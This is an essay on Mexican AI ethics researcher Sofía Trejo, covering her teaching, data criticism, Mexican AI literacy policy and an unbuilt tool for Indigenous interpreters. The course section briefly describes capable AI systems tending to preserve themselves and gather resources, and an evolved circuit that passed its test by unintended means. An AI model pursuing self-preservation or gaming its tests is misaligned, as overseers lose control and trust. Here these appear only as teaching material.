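# Sofía Trejo on Latin America and the Global South in AI Governance

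## Sofía Trejo's background and early teaching on AI

Sofía Trejo is a mathematician who works on the ethics and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI), especially in Mexico and Latin America. She argues that a few actors in rich countries build AI and write most of the rules for it, while countries such as Mexico supply data and live with the effects but have little say over either. She has developed this argument in interviews, policy advice and research since 2020, and parts of it appear in undated notes for a university course.

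### From mathematics to AI ethics

Trejo studied mathematics, earning her first degree at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) and her doctorate at the University of Warwick in England. She then did postdoctoral work at Imperial College London and the University of São Paulo. The fullest public account of her career is *Dr. Sofía Trejo*, a profile from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), an organisation of researchers.

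In Mexico, Trejo taught AI ethics to undergraduates and postgraduates at UNAM and at ITAM, a private university in Mexico City. She has also run workshops outside universities and worked to bring ethics into the curricula of AI programmes, according to the *Global Directory* of A+ Alliance, a feminist coalition on AI. In 2020 she led research for the ethics group of the National AI Agenda for Mexico, a set of policy proposals. In 2021 and 2022 she sat on the advisory council of the Federal Institute of Telecommunications, then the country's telecoms regulator.

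Accounts of the first role differ slightly. IPIE describes her as the leader of the ethics group, whereas Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *When AI is not the solution* (2023), the announcement of a seminar she gave, describes her as a co-leader of the whole agenda. The narrower account is more specific and probably safer.

That seminar took place at Trejo's own workplace, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research centre in Spain. By April 2023 she was a researcher in its High Performance Artificial Intelligence group, and the seminar is the latest dated evidence for the post. The centre's undated staff list, *People*, includes her in the same group, and an undated IPIE page also places her in Barcelona. So the best-documented part of her research on the Global South comes from a well-equipped European institution, while her earlier career is split evenly between Latin American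 and British universities.

### Three terms

"Global North" is shorthand for the richer countries with more power over world rules and markets, and "Global South" for the poorer ones with less, many of them former colonies. The terms don't strictly follow geography, since Australia belongs to the North. The division is also rough. Mexico has belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, since 1994, but it usually counts as part of the South. The A+ Alliance directory describes Trejo's focus as "Mexico and the Global South(s)", and the plural allows for the different conditions under which countries such as Mexico, Kenya and Indonesia encounter AI.

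AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that guide how people build and use AI. Examples include a national law on automated decisions, a treaty on autonomous weapons, and a technical standard agreed by a committee of engineers. For a country that imports most of its AI, it matters a lot who is present when others make these rules.

The third term, data extractivism, means taking data from people or places in a way that leaves control and profit with outsiders. The analogy is to mining, where a foreign firm ships out ore, refines it elsewhere and sells the finished product back. Similarly, a foreign platform can collect the speech, photographs or location records of people in Mexico, train a commercial system on them abroad, and then sell that system to Mexican buyers. The analogy is imperfect because copying data, unlike mining ore, does not use it up. But the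 complaint about control still applies, because the people who supplied the data have no say in what others make of it and no share in the returns.

An article in UNAM's magazine, Revista de la Universidad de México, which Trejo did not write, draws on a map of generative AI by the group Estampa. It discusses both the lithium that AI requires and the workers in Uganda who moderate its most violent and sexually graphic material. The article is useful because it covers extraction in both the literal sense of mining and the figurative sense of taking people's labor and data. But it also describes everyone whose photographs and other data companies collect as a victim, which obscures the differences between countries. If companies take data from people in both Madrid and Oaxaca, the argument that the South is specifically wronged has to rest on where the profits go and where decisions are made.

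### The UNAM course: what AI safety is about

Trejo covered some of these topics in a Spanish-language course on AI ethics at UNAM, titled "The role of AI in society". Notes for two of its sessions are online but undated. The latest works cited in them are from 2018, including a *Nature* paper published in the last months of that year, so the notes are from late 2018 at the earliest. Trejo describes China's Social Credit System as still to come, which suggests a date not long afterwards.

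The opening session of Trejo's *El rol de la IA en la sociedad* starts with uses of AI that were already familiar: screening job applicants, deciding on loans and mortgages, advising judges on prison sentences, directing police patrols, and driving cars. She teaches ethics to people who build such systems because humans used to do these tasks and the tasks have a social side, so a machine that takes them over must meet the social requirements too.

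The session then turns to a more abstract worry, which AI researchers call value alignment: how to make a capable system pursue what people actually want. Trejo builds it up from decision theory. An agent that faces several possible actions gives each possible outcome a value, or utility, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action *a*, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the value of the outcome. In the standard theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Trejo adopts the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's claim that any system's preferences fit this form unless it has weaknesses that would lead it to lose resources for nothing.

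A utility function written by a human raises two difficulties. It may fail to match human values, which are very hard to define. And a sufficiently capable system, whatever its goal, will tend to protect its own existence and gather physical and computing resources, because both help it reach that goal. Trejo adds a mathematical reason why a small omission can matter a great deal. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will tend to push the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so carries no penalty and may slightly improve the objective. For instance, a traffic controller designed only to shorten journeys might fill a quiet street with cars. Trejo's own example is King Midas, whose wish was granted literally.

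She is much less sure about timing. Students read a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI. Experts did no better than non-experts, and they tended to predict that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they made the prediction.

A second session, on the future, divides the field into AI safety and AI governance. Trejo treats safety as the technical side and sorts its problems into three groups. Interpretability means seeing which features of the world a system has encoded and how it uses them. Value specification means expressing ethical principles in formal terms, learning human preferences, and limiting extreme side effects. The third group, guarantees, covers measuring how likely unsafe behaviour is and restricting how a system may explore.

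Her example is a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. They wanted to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. They arranged a network of transistors using an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate designs and keeps varying the best ones. One of the resulting circuits instead worked as a radio, picking up waves from a nearby computer. It passed the researchers' test but did something they had not imagined, so it is a good small example of all three problems.

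### The UNAM course: what governance is about

Trejo defines AI governance as the effort to understand the context and institutions in which people build and deploy AI, and to make it more likely that the builders have the incentives, goals, time and resources to benefit humanity. This is narrower than the definition above and focuses on how to help the builders act well. People who live with AI but do not build it appear as beneficiaries or possible victims.

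Trejo begins with race dynamics. If AI becomes a critical military tool, states and other actors will try to control it and keep it secret, and their hurry will lead them to cut corners on safety. She asks the class whether the remedy is laws, treaties, or regulation of production standards, and leaves the question open.

Next she turns to inequality, where the notes come closest to her later argument. She writes that AI will probably widen the gaps within societies and between countries. It may replace middle-class workers as well as factory workers, pushing both into lower-paid jobs. It also seems to be creating new international monopolies, which leave income less widely distributed. At the start of the session she had warned of a worldwide economy in which a handful of companies control the market. She asks whether a universal wage could work on a global scale. She presents the gap between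 countries as a likely result of automation and market power. In the notes she does not yet link that gap to data, or discuss where the training data come from and who profits from them.

The longest part deals with human rights, which Trejo considers a good legal basis for AI policy because countries already recognise them and because violating them costs a great deal in reputation. Her cases are:

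- China's Social Credit System, as a threat to equal treatment and to freedom of movement;
- the more than 50,000 Twitter accounts with links to Russian bots that posted automatically around the US election of 2016;
- a study by Stanford researchers who trained neural networks to detect sexual orientation from photographs, without the subjects' consent;
- an experiment in which Facebook and Cornell researchers altered the news feeds of some 700,000 users.

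She describes the last of these slightly inaccurately, as a test of whether a changed feed would keep people on the site longer. The researchers wanted to know whether seeing fewer positive or negative posts changed the mood of users' own posts. A larger problem is that the cases fit poorly with her reason for relying on rights, because in each of them a state, a company or a research team went ahead anyway. Reputation restrains an actor that needs the good opinion of the people it affects, but a dominant platform or a powerful government may not need it much.

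### Where the course sent its students

For further work Trejo lists eight institutions under safety and three under governance. Two of them appear on both lists, which leaves nine.

| Institution | Country | Listed under |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | United States | Safety |
| Future of Life Institute | United States | Safety and governance |
| Future of Humanity Institute (closed in 2024) | United Kingdom | Safety and governance |
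| University of California, Berkeley | United States | Safety |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (part of Berkeley) | United States | Safety |
| Australian National University | Australia | Safety |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | Safety |
| OpenAI | United States | Safety |
| Data & Society | United States | Governance |

Trejo suggests two documents that students can sign straight away, both hosted by the Future of Life Institute. The first is the Asilomar principles, a list of commitments for AI development that came out of a 2017 conference in California. She picks out the principles on avoiding a race, human values, privacy and the common good. The second is a call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

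Every institution on the list is in a rich English-speaking country, and the suggested readings add the World Economic Forum and the Australian Human Rights Commission but nothing from Latin America. Trejo does not remark on this. A course at Mexico's national university taught the governance of AI almost wholly through the institutions of the Global North, and invited its students to take part by signing texts that others had written. It would be unfair to criticize Trejo much for this, because a lecturer in Lisbon or Seoul around 2018 would have drawn up much the same list. The money and the research groups were in the countries on it. Still, there were regional alternatives, at least on rights. Derechos Digitales, a non-profit that works on digital rights in Latin America, had by then been active for more than a decade, and Trejo has collaborated with it, according to IPIE.

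Latin America comes up only once in these two classes, as a source of data in the opening session. Trejo presents the Moral Machine experiment, in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers. Latin American countries formed a clear subgroup within a Southern cluster that also included France and some territories under French influence, while the Western cluster included North America without Mexico. People in more unequal countries also leaned more towards saving the rich. Trejo presents German regulation alongside these results, but the session doesn't address what a Mexican or Brazilian regulator might do with them. Neither class deals with Mexico, though others in the course may well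 have done so.

The main question in the notes is how the people who build AI can make it safe and good for humanity in general. Her later work has a different emphasis. In a 2020 interview, Ábrego's *Contra la ética utilitaria en la ciencia de datos*, she stressed that data are only a limited representation of reality. In 2023 she presented a project with Indigenous interpreters in Mexico that ended in a decision not to use AI at all, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center announcement. She has not described this as a change of mind, and it need not be one. An introductory course surveys a field as it stands, and the notes already included worries about monopoly, inequality between countries and human rights.

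## 2020 to 2022: criticism of data and AI education policy in Mexico

In 2020 Trejo was working for the AI alliance of Mexico's national science council, Conacyt. That autumn *Clavigero*, a magazine of the Jesuit university ITESO, published her interview with Víctor Hugo Ábrego, in which she criticised how her own field treats data. Over the next two years she raised a related concern with Mexico's telecoms regulator about who does and doesn't understand AI.

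### Who chooses what to measure

Trejo told Ábrego that AI systems imitate their data as if it were reality. A system can therefore learn only the distinctions that people put into the data. If its designers define two genders, it will assign everyone to one of them, including people who belong to neither.

The choice of categories is part of a wider choice about what to measure and how. Trejo gives the example of gross domestic product. Some critics would rather judge a society's progress by happiness than by wealth, and a government that took their advice would pay attention to different things. The GDP figure may be accurate in both cases. She objects that people treat numbers as objective and forget that someone with particular opinions decided which ones to collect.

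The output of these systems then shapes the next round of data. Search results limit what people read, which influences how they think and write, and the paths they follow online become data for new search systems. Trejo therefore calls users both the raw material and the workforce of the technology. Companies build the system from users' behaviour, and users keep it running because their clicks show which results were useful. Without those clicks, a company would have to pay people to judge the results.

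"Workforce" is the more debatable word, since people produce the clicks while doing something they wanted to do anyway, and they get a free search engine in return. But it adds users' labour to the idea of data extractivism, whose mining analogy covers only the raw material. Trejo does not use the term "data extractivism" in this interview, and she does not distinguish between users in rich and poor countries.

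### The hiring example

Most of the gender problems Trejo had investigated involved language. She describes a CV-screening tool trained on the CVs of a company where most employees had been men for generations. It ranked men above women with the same abilities. The designers removed direct references to gender, but this didn't help, because women and men tend to write differently and the system had learned to recognise men by their language. Trejo doesn't name the company, but her account resembles a 2018 Reuters report about a recruiting tool that Amazon had abandoned.

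Employers can use other software to word their job adverts more neutrally, which may encourage more women to apply. They then have to publicise the adverts, perhaps by paying Facebook or Google, and those platforms decide who sees them. According to Trejo, research has shown that adverts related to science, technology, engineering and mathematics reach men more often than women.

Some invented figures show how these steps combine. Suppose an advert reaches 600 men and 400 women, all equally qualified. The neutral wording works perfectly, so 10% of each group apply, which gives 60 men and 40 women. The screening system passes 50% of the men and 40% of the women, leaving 30 men and 16 women. Women made up 40% of the audience but only 35% of the shortlist. The ratio of women to men on the shortlist is the product of three ratios, one for each step:

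(400 / 600) × (10% / 10%) × (40% / 50%) ≈ 0.53

Wording affects only the middle ratio, which is already 1. To improve the result, someone has to change one of the other two steps:

| Change, with neutral wording throughout | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Screening passes 50% of each group | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Advert reaches 500 men and 500 women | 25 | 20 | 44% |
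| Both changes | 25 | 25 | 50% |

Neutral wording can still help. If the old wording had led only 7.5% of the women to apply, 12 would have made the shortlist instead of 16. But for wording alone to raise the number of women to 30, nearly 19% of the women who saw the advert would have to apply, almost twice the rate for men.

The example also shows how the loop works. If the firm hires at random from the original shortlist and trains its next screening system on the people it hired, about two thirds of the successful candidates in the new data will be men. Trejo told Ábrego that her dream was to study how gender problems build up step by step.

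### Are AI systems utilitarian?

Trejo also argues more broadly that systems like AI represent a utilitarian ethics. They work statistically, so they make mistakes, and a mistake can lead to someone being refused a loan or a university place. She asks whether people want to use optimisation and automation to solve social problems, and which problems they would rather solve another way.

This is too strong as a claim about all AI. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone equally. The CV tool instead looked for people who resembled past employees, and a utilitarian could easily condemn it. In the expected-utility formula that Trejo taught at UNAM, U can stand for any value. Designers can also add constraints, such as requiring that the pass rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points. Or they can design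 a system to do as well as possible for the group that fares worst, which is closer to the view of John Rawls, one of utilitarianism's best-known critics.

A narrower version of the claim is much more convincing. Designers commonly train a system to make as few errors as possible on average, and an average lets small gains for many people outweigh serious losses for a few. Suppose a lender has 900 applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority. One model is wrong about 2% of the majority and 20% of the minority, for a total of 38 errors. Another is wrong about 4% of each group, for a total of 40. A lender that looks only at the total will choose the first model, even though it is wrong about one in five minority applicants. This is a version of a standard objection to utilitarianism, and it applies to many real systems.

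The question of who sets the goal also remains. A fairness constraint has to come from someone who has the power to impose it and has decided which groups to compare. In the hiring example, the employer controls the advert's wording, but the platform controls its delivery. Neither a firm in Guadalajara nor a small firm in Ohio can add a constraint to a delivery system that Facebook or Google runs, but American courts and regulators can reach those companies more easily than Mexican ones can. Trejo doesn't make this geographical argument in the interview, but it is a good reason for someone who shares her view of data to care about AI governance in the Global South.

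Constraints also don't settle whether a decision should be automated at all. In Trejo's view, people are using AI to optimise processes such as discrimination instead of making a real effort to find solutions. She thought the strongest resistance came from non-governmental organisations and journalists, because academics often have little incentive to oppose their own institutions. Even so, she wanted universities to lead the change by making interdisciplinary training compulsory for people who build these systems.

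### From the National AI Agenda to the regulator

The National AI Agenda also dates from 2020. Trejo led research for its ethics group. An OECD reference list credits the Agenda to the coalition IA2030Mx, so its ethics proposals are the coalition's and not necessarily Trejo's personal views.

The Agenda also came from outside the government. Another recommendation to the Federal Institute of Telecommunications (IFT) describes a similar effort in 2019, when civil society groups, academics and companies sketched a national AI strategy with some government representatives. It would need action from public authorities, and none of these efforts led to a lasting national strategy.

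Trejo's seat on the IFT's advisory council brought her closer to a regulator with the power to act, though the council could only advise it. The council's members came from companies, civil society and universities, as its president noted at a meeting Trejo attended in October 2021 (Consejo Consultivo del IFT, *Versión estenográfica de la Quinta Sesión Ordinaria del Consejo Consultivo*, 2021).

### The right to understand AI

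On 2 June 2022 the advisory council of Mexico's Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT) approved a recommendation on critical algorithmic literacy. All 14 members named in the text voted for it. The document, *Recomendaciones que emite el Consejo Consultivo del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones* (2022), defines this literacy as both a social need and a right, under which people in every part of society should have the knowledge and tools to analyse critically what AI does, or could do, to their lives, society and the environment.

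The recommendation is a collective text, but there is good evidence that Trejo was responsible for it. The agenda for the council's next meeting lists the recommendation with the initials "STA", for Sofía Trejo Abad, and other items with the initials of other members. According to the minutes, the Consejo Consultivo del IFT's *Séptima Sesión Ordinaria de 2022 del VI Consejo Consultivo* (2022), she reported at that meeting that she had made the changes her colleagues wanted, including a new explanation of the title.

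That explanation is probably the passage closest to Trejo's own words. It gives reasons for not using the more common term "digital literacy". According to the passage, the teaching should cover everything involved in making and using AI, from mass data collection to the manufacture of devices. It should also draw on critical theory in philosophy, history and the social sciences, so that people can decide how to relate to these systems and manage their own privacy. Without such understanding, the text adds, people lose some of their autonomy and self-determination.

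The council said that knowledge about AI is limited, especially in languages other than English, and concentrated among a few actors, mainly developers. It argued that this keeps the public out of debates about AI and makes it harder for people to seek justice when a system harms them. Trejo makes a similar argument about countries rather than citizens and companies.

To show the scale of the problem, the council cited the IFT's 2021 national survey of internet users, in which 67.8% had not heard of AI. That figure predates ChatGPT and is surely out of date. It also measures whether people recognised the term, not whether they could judge an automated decision. Among those who had heard of AI, half said that it collected their data when they browsed social networks, and only 27.4% mentioned internet searches. These answers support the council's argument better, because they suggest that even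 the better informed had only a partial idea of where their data went.

The council proposed eight lines of action:

1. Offer courses, talks and teaching materials on critical algorithmic literacy.
2. Cover the many sectors that use AI, above all health, work and education, and teach the technical side together with ethics and the humanities.
3. Fit the content to Mexico and to marginalised groups, including women, LGBT people and Indigenous peoples, and explain how AI can reinforce discrimination.
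4. Explain how people design and deploy AI, including the materials, technology and human labour that it requires.
5. Extend the surveys to show how knowledge varies between groups, such as rural and urban residents.
6. Use the results to tailor materials to each group.
7. Work with the education ministry and with schools and universities.
8. Make the materials easier to find on the IFT's website and promote them on social media.

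The fourth line could have brought data extractivism into public education, since teachers would have to explain where the minerals and the labour come from. But the list overall is weaker than the diagnosis. If developers hold most of the knowledge, it is partly because they keep it to themselves, and no course for the public will change that. The council called literacy a right but proposed neither a way to claim it nor a duty for companies to explain their systems. In fairness, a telecoms regulator had little power over AI companies, but it already ran courses and surveys.

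### What the IFT did in 2023

A+ Alliance's directory entry *Sofía Trejo* credits Trejo with the recommendation and says the IFT would implement it in 2023 through a national digital literacy programme. The programme took place, but there is little sign of the recommendation in it.

The IFT planned to include AI in its 2023 courses for five of seven groups: children, older adults, people with disabilities, teachers, and girls and women. The teachers' course was to cover the effects of AI on teaching. But the plan mentions neither the council's recommendation nor critical algorithmic literacy. It also classes AI, big data and virtual reality as advanced skills for people whose jobs require them. The council had wanted everyone to be able to question AI, whether or not they used it at work.

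None of the courses in the IFT's *Informe de resultados*, its account of what it delivered that year, was about AI. Children programmed small robots and built things in Minecraft. Older adults learned to use mobile phones, banking apps and TikTok, and teachers learned to use tools for online classes. AI may have come up in the robotics lessons, but the IFT doesn't report it. The best-attended live session was a workshop on WhatsApp safety, which the IFT ran with WhatsApp's owner, Meta. The workshop may well have been useful, but it fell short of critical literacy, since Meta also owns Facebook, one of the platforms whose selective advertising Trejo had criticised.

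The IFT says the programme reached 7,804 people. Even this overstates its reach, because the count includes 2,273 plays of two recorded talks on users' rights.

Luis Miguel Martínez Cervantes, president of the Consejo Consultivo del IFT, told the council's June 2022 meeting that nobody could trace recommendations once they reached the IFT's departments, and that the departments gave no direct feedback. Other members were more positive. One pointed to a website on IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, which the IFT had created after a recommendation, and another noted that the IFT sometimes took up ideas years later. The council asked for an open online tool that would show what became of each proposal.

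A constitutional reform in December 2024 provided for the abolition of the IFT, which limited the time for acting on the literacy recommendation. The advisory council met for the last time on 15 July 2025. Eurídice Palma, who had voted for the recommendation with Trejo three years earlier, opened the meeting, according to the Consejo Consultivo del IFT's *Versión estenográfica de la Séptima Sesión Ordinaria del 2025* (2025).

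### Mexican AI policy up to 2026

The rest of Mexican AI policy has also been hard to sustain. In 2018 Mexico launched what Secihti, the science ministry that succeeded Conacyt, calls the first AI strategy in Latin America. It also took a leading part in international discussions. By 2024 it had no national AI strategy, according to UNESCO's *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), an assessment to which more than 250 people and organisations contributed.

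UNESCO cites the 2023 Latin American AI Index, in which Mexico scored 2.78 points for vision and institutions (the regional average was 33.68) and 8.33 for strategy (the average was 35.41). Mexico did much better on transparency, coming second among 138 countries in another ranking for its legal right to information. UNESCO therefore suggested that Mexico could build AI governance on two autonomous bodies, the IFT and the transparency institute, INAI. The December 2024 reform provided for abolishing both.

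Legislators and experts have continued to make proposals. In May 2023 Loyola Vera, a federal deputy from the conservative National Action Party, proposed a law on the ethical regulation of AI and robotics (*Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto por el que se expide la Ley*, 2023). A year later UNESCO found that Mexico still regulated AI only indirectly, through laws on matters such as personal data and discrimination. In August 2024 Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) published recommendations on AI and human rights. The nine authors include Salma Jalife, who had voted for the literacy recommendation, but not Trejo.

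On 29 January 2026, the science ministry and the new digital transformation agency presented a declaration of ethics and good practices for AI. In Secihti's *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026), the minister, Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez, calls it a roadmap for policy decisions and says that AI in government should extend rights, reduce inequality and improve access to essential services. Trejo and her colleagues on the council could have supported these aims. But the declaration is not a law, and it could lapse quickly, as the 2018 strategy did.

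This history partly supports Trejo's argument that a few actors in rich countries control AI. UNESCO agrees that a dozen companies and two countries, the United States and China, account for much of the industry, although China isn't clearly part of the Global North. But Mexican governments let the early strategy lapse and dismantled the regulator that might have taught people about AI. UNESCO also notes that other countries at a similar level of development made important advances after 2018, while Mexico lost its lead. Those countries faced the same foreign companies, so the power of those companies can't fully explain why Mexico has had so little AI policy of its own.

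## 2022 to 2023: an AI project with Indigenous interpreters that was not built

In 2022 Trejo helped lead an attempt to design an AI system that its users in Mexico would control. It was meant for people who interpret between Spanish and Indigenous languages, mainly in the justice system. After three workshops with interpreters in Oaxaca, the team decided not to build it.

Trejo led the project with the computer scientist Iván Meza. According to the project's website, *Co-designing technology with indigenous interpreters*, the linguist Hamlet Antonio García Zúñiga advised them, and Gaby León Ortiz, a Mixtec interpreter, was their link to the community. The four co-wrote the paper that explains the decision, *When AI is not the solution: Towards integral co-design processes*. The paper is undated, but Trejo (2023) presented the same decision in a talk in Barcelona on 20 April that year.

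### The argument about colonialism and extractivism

Building AI takes large amounts of data, computing infrastructure and specialised knowledge. Trejo and colleagues argue that, as a result, most of the work is done by private companies or by projects that involve them. They cite a 2022 chapter by Trejo, "Entre la técnica y la práctica" ("Between technique and practice"), for this point. The longer Spanish version of the paper, *Cuando la IA no es la solución*, refers specifically to the big technology companies.

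The authors then reason that people build their own ideas, habits and problems into the technology they develop. If a few companies develop most AI, everyone else has to live with systems designed around other people's circumstances. Most of them have no part in designing or running these systems, and the profits go to a few. The authors conclude that the dominant AI systems reproduce colonialism and extractivism.

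They owe this last step largely to Paola Ricaurte, a researcher at Tecnológico de Monterrey, whose 2019 and 2022 articles they cite for it. Ricaurte also helped design their workshops. In a later speech, reported by González (2026), she applied the word "extractivism" to the whole life cycle of AI, from mining to data. Her chapter *AI, Ethics, and Coloniality* argues that ethical frameworks from powerful actors are inadequate if they ignore differences in power. Trejo's team tried to address power directly by changing who would own the system.

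The claim that AI systems are colonial is harder to accept than the claim that they often fit people badly, because designers who know little about their users produce poor tools in any country. The authors' best evidence that they are colonial concerns data about Indigenous peoples. Colonisers replaced Indigenous ways of keeping information with their own, and the Mexican state inherited the colonisers' system. Mexico's 2020 census found 7.36 million people over the age of three who spoke an Indigenous language, but 11.8 million who lived in an Indigenous household and more than 23 million who identified as Indigenous. Which figure is used matters because some public funding depends on the percentage of speakers. According to the Spanish version, past governments kept language as the one constant test and dropped other criteria that had raised the Indigenous share.

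This illustrates Trejo's earlier point that someone always decides what to count. Here the Mexican state, rather than a foreign company, collects and controls the data, so the argument about extractivism applies within countries as well as between them.

### Interpreters in the justice system

Since 2001 the Mexican constitution has given Indigenous people the right, in any trial, to an interpreter and a defender who know their language and culture. This right is hard to fulfil because the country legally recognises 364 variants of Indigenous languages. In Oaxaca in 2012, about 91% of Indigenous inmates had gone through their proceedings without an interpreter.

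Some of those inmates probably spoke good Spanish. But interpreters at the workshops described cases in which authorities could not or would not pay for interpretation and got defendants to give up their right to it. The interpreter then had to sign a statement that the defendant's Spanish was good enough. Trejo and colleagues call this extremely serious, because even someone who speaks Spanish well may not understand legal terms.

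In 2014 Mexico had 555 certified or accredited legal interpreters, about one for every 13,000 speakers of Indigenous languages in the 2020 census. Most of them (463) had only the accreditation, and the count covered the better-known languages, such as Zapotec, Maya and Nahuatl. The authors' comparison with 2007, which implies an almost fortyfold increase, is unreliable. They give a figure of 14 bilingual interpreters for that year, but the government document they quote refers to 14 bilingual public defenders, who are lawyers.

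Court interpreting is insecure work. Courts often find interpreters through friends instead of the official register, and call them at short notice without a proper contract. If a hearing starts two hours late and lasts ten minutes, the court pays for ten minutes. The team thought interpreters could press for better conditions if they had their own statistics on these problems.

### From identifying languages to a conversational agent

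The project grew out of an online event on digital self-determination that Trejo co-organised in late 2021. The team's first idea was a tool to identify the language of someone in detention. For the Mayan family, a linguist can do this with five to ten everyday words, such as "sun", "water" and "egg". Differences between the words show whether the language belongs to the eastern or western division, then which branch and which group. The AI system would have done something similar in a few exchanges with the speaker.

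The team discussed this with CEPIADET, an Indigenous organisation of interpreters and translators in Oaxaca. The discussion suggested that the tool would be useful, but the authorities would have to adopt it, and identifying a person's language would not provide an interpreter. The team also wanted to promote Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves, their languages and their territories. A tool that depended on the government would have fitted badly with that aim.

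The team therefore turned to a conversational agent, a program that helps users through dialogue. Interpreters would talk to it in Spanish about their assignments, report problems such as discrimination, and help build shared resources. For a glossary, for example, the agent would ask some interpreters to suggest legal terms and then others to comment on the definitions. Administrators would check the results before adding them.

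Interpreters' organisations would be the second group of users. They would see combined data without private information, and could use it to plan programmes or argue for policy changes.

The team planned three stages:

1. Design the agent and the method of working with interpreters, and assess whether the project was feasible.
2. Build a prototype and evaluate the method.
3. Deploy the agent.

The later stages would also include training and infrastructure, so that interpreters' organisations could run the agent and manage its data themselves. Trejo and colleagues mention earlier chatbots that served their users, including one for disputing traffic fines and one for a trade union. They saw the handover to the interpreters' organisations as the main difference between their project and those chatbots.

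### The CARE principles in practice

The team based its methods on the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The authors were unusually specific about what each principle required of them:

| Principle | Measures |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Plan for an agent that would help individual interpreters and their organisations, with training and equipment to run it |
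| Authority to control | Consent forms and clear rules for data; a Spanish version of the paper; results open to comment from everyone who took part |
| Responsibility | A research protocol setting out roles, expected benefits and the budget; payment, food and transport for participants; videos of interpreters speaking in their own languages |
| Ethics | An Indigenous interpreter on the research team; workshops to reduce the difference in knowledge between researchers and participants |

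Most of these measures could be useful in projects without AI. Paying people is especially important when the research is about their poor pay. The team also published a template for the protocol, which other groups can adapt.

The interpreters still lacked full control, because they could comment on the research but never negotiated its terms. The A+ Alliance, which sponsored the project, had settled the research products and their licences in advance. The team had planned a workshop on the collaboration agreement but replaced it with one on data sovereignty, reasoning that the interpreters would negotiate better once they knew more about how others collect and use data. This was sensible, but the team then postponed the agreement to the second stage, which never took place.

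Trejo discussed such agreements on 26 January 2023 in a dialogue organised by Derechos Digitales. According to Derechos Digitales' *Feminist reflections for the development of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she said that any decision to open up information has to rest on agreements within each project and with each community, and that communities should decide whether to make knowledge public. She distinguished sharing something with each person from sharing it with the world. Other speakers in the same series argued for open data, which anyone can reuse. The two positions are compatible if openness applies mainly to governments, but a community that refuses publication must be able to enforce that refusal.

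Karla Prudencio, who spoke alongside Trejo and Meza, described a stricter standard for starting a project. In her work with Meza, she said, "we only go to communities when they call us". Trejo's team went to CEPIADET with its own idea, although a CEPIADET interpreter had helped raise the problem of access to justice at the 2021 event.

### What the interpreters wanted

The workshops took place in the city of Oaxaca on 7 and 8 October 2022 and lasted about seven hours in total. They covered conversational agents, data sovereignty and gender. The paper thanks ten interpreters by name, including León Ortiz, a co-author. The other nine spoke six Indigenous languages between them and had one to eight years of experience.

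The researchers asked them to write a script for a conversation in which someone requests an interpreting job. Payment soon came up. The interpreters wanted an agent that would let them:

- check their schedule and what kind of hearing to expect;
- keep track of payments, which were often slow;
- find templates for contracts;
- follow changes in the law;
- look up the location of courts and prisons, and how to get there;
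- report experiences such as discrimination.

Only the last item clearly matches the original plan to gather evidence for policy, though payment records might also have helped. CEPIADET wanted statistics on the profession, but the individual interpreters did not see a need for them. Trejo and colleagues say this was mainly because interpreting was not their primary work. None of the women who took part made a living from it alone, and they did it to help people from their communities and to keep their languages and cultures alive.

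The participants did care about data in general. In one community, they said, the government's budget for the health centre covered printer ink when the centre needed a water tank, so residents raised the money for the tank. Another community held an assembly during the COVID-19 pandemic to count how many people wanted a vaccine. It gave the number to health workers and received doses before other communities nearby. That count is perhaps the project's best example of data sovereignty, because the community chose the question, collected the answers and benefited quickly, without needing AI.

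### Why the team decided not to build it

The agent needed users to contribute actively and repeatedly, or there would be no glossary and little data. The team found that the interpreters did not expect to help develop the technology or to produce collective knowledge. The interpreters also needed an organisation that could operate and monitor the system after the handover, and the team found no group in a position to do this.

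The authors concluded that they should not develop the system "for the time being". Real co-design, which means designing a system with its future users from the choice of goals onward, was impossible without active users. Control would also have stayed with the researchers, since there was no organisation to take over.

According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's abstract of Trejo's talk, AI was the wrong tool if the aim was to follow the chosen principles at every stage. That conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Someone who cared less about data sovereignty might have built a simpler agent that provided contract templates, legal updates and directions to prisons, all of which the interpreters had asked for. The university could have run it.

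There is a good argument for the team's caution, at least about complaints and case information. Some language variants may have only one working interpreter. If the agent gave the language and court when reporting a discrimination complaint, that interpreter would be easy to identify even without a name. An organisation that interpreters trusted would have to decide what to publish and take responsibility for mistakes. But these concerns do not apply to a bus timetable, and the team could have separated the two kinds of service.

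The evidence on the first condition is also weaker than it looks. The data sovereignty workshop included a group exercise on the role interpreters might play in the project, but the facilitators used the time to answer questions instead, because many participants were still unsure what a conversational agent was, what this one might look like and how much work it would require. People who are unsure what a project involves may well not want to help run it, and some might have changed their minds after trying a prototype.

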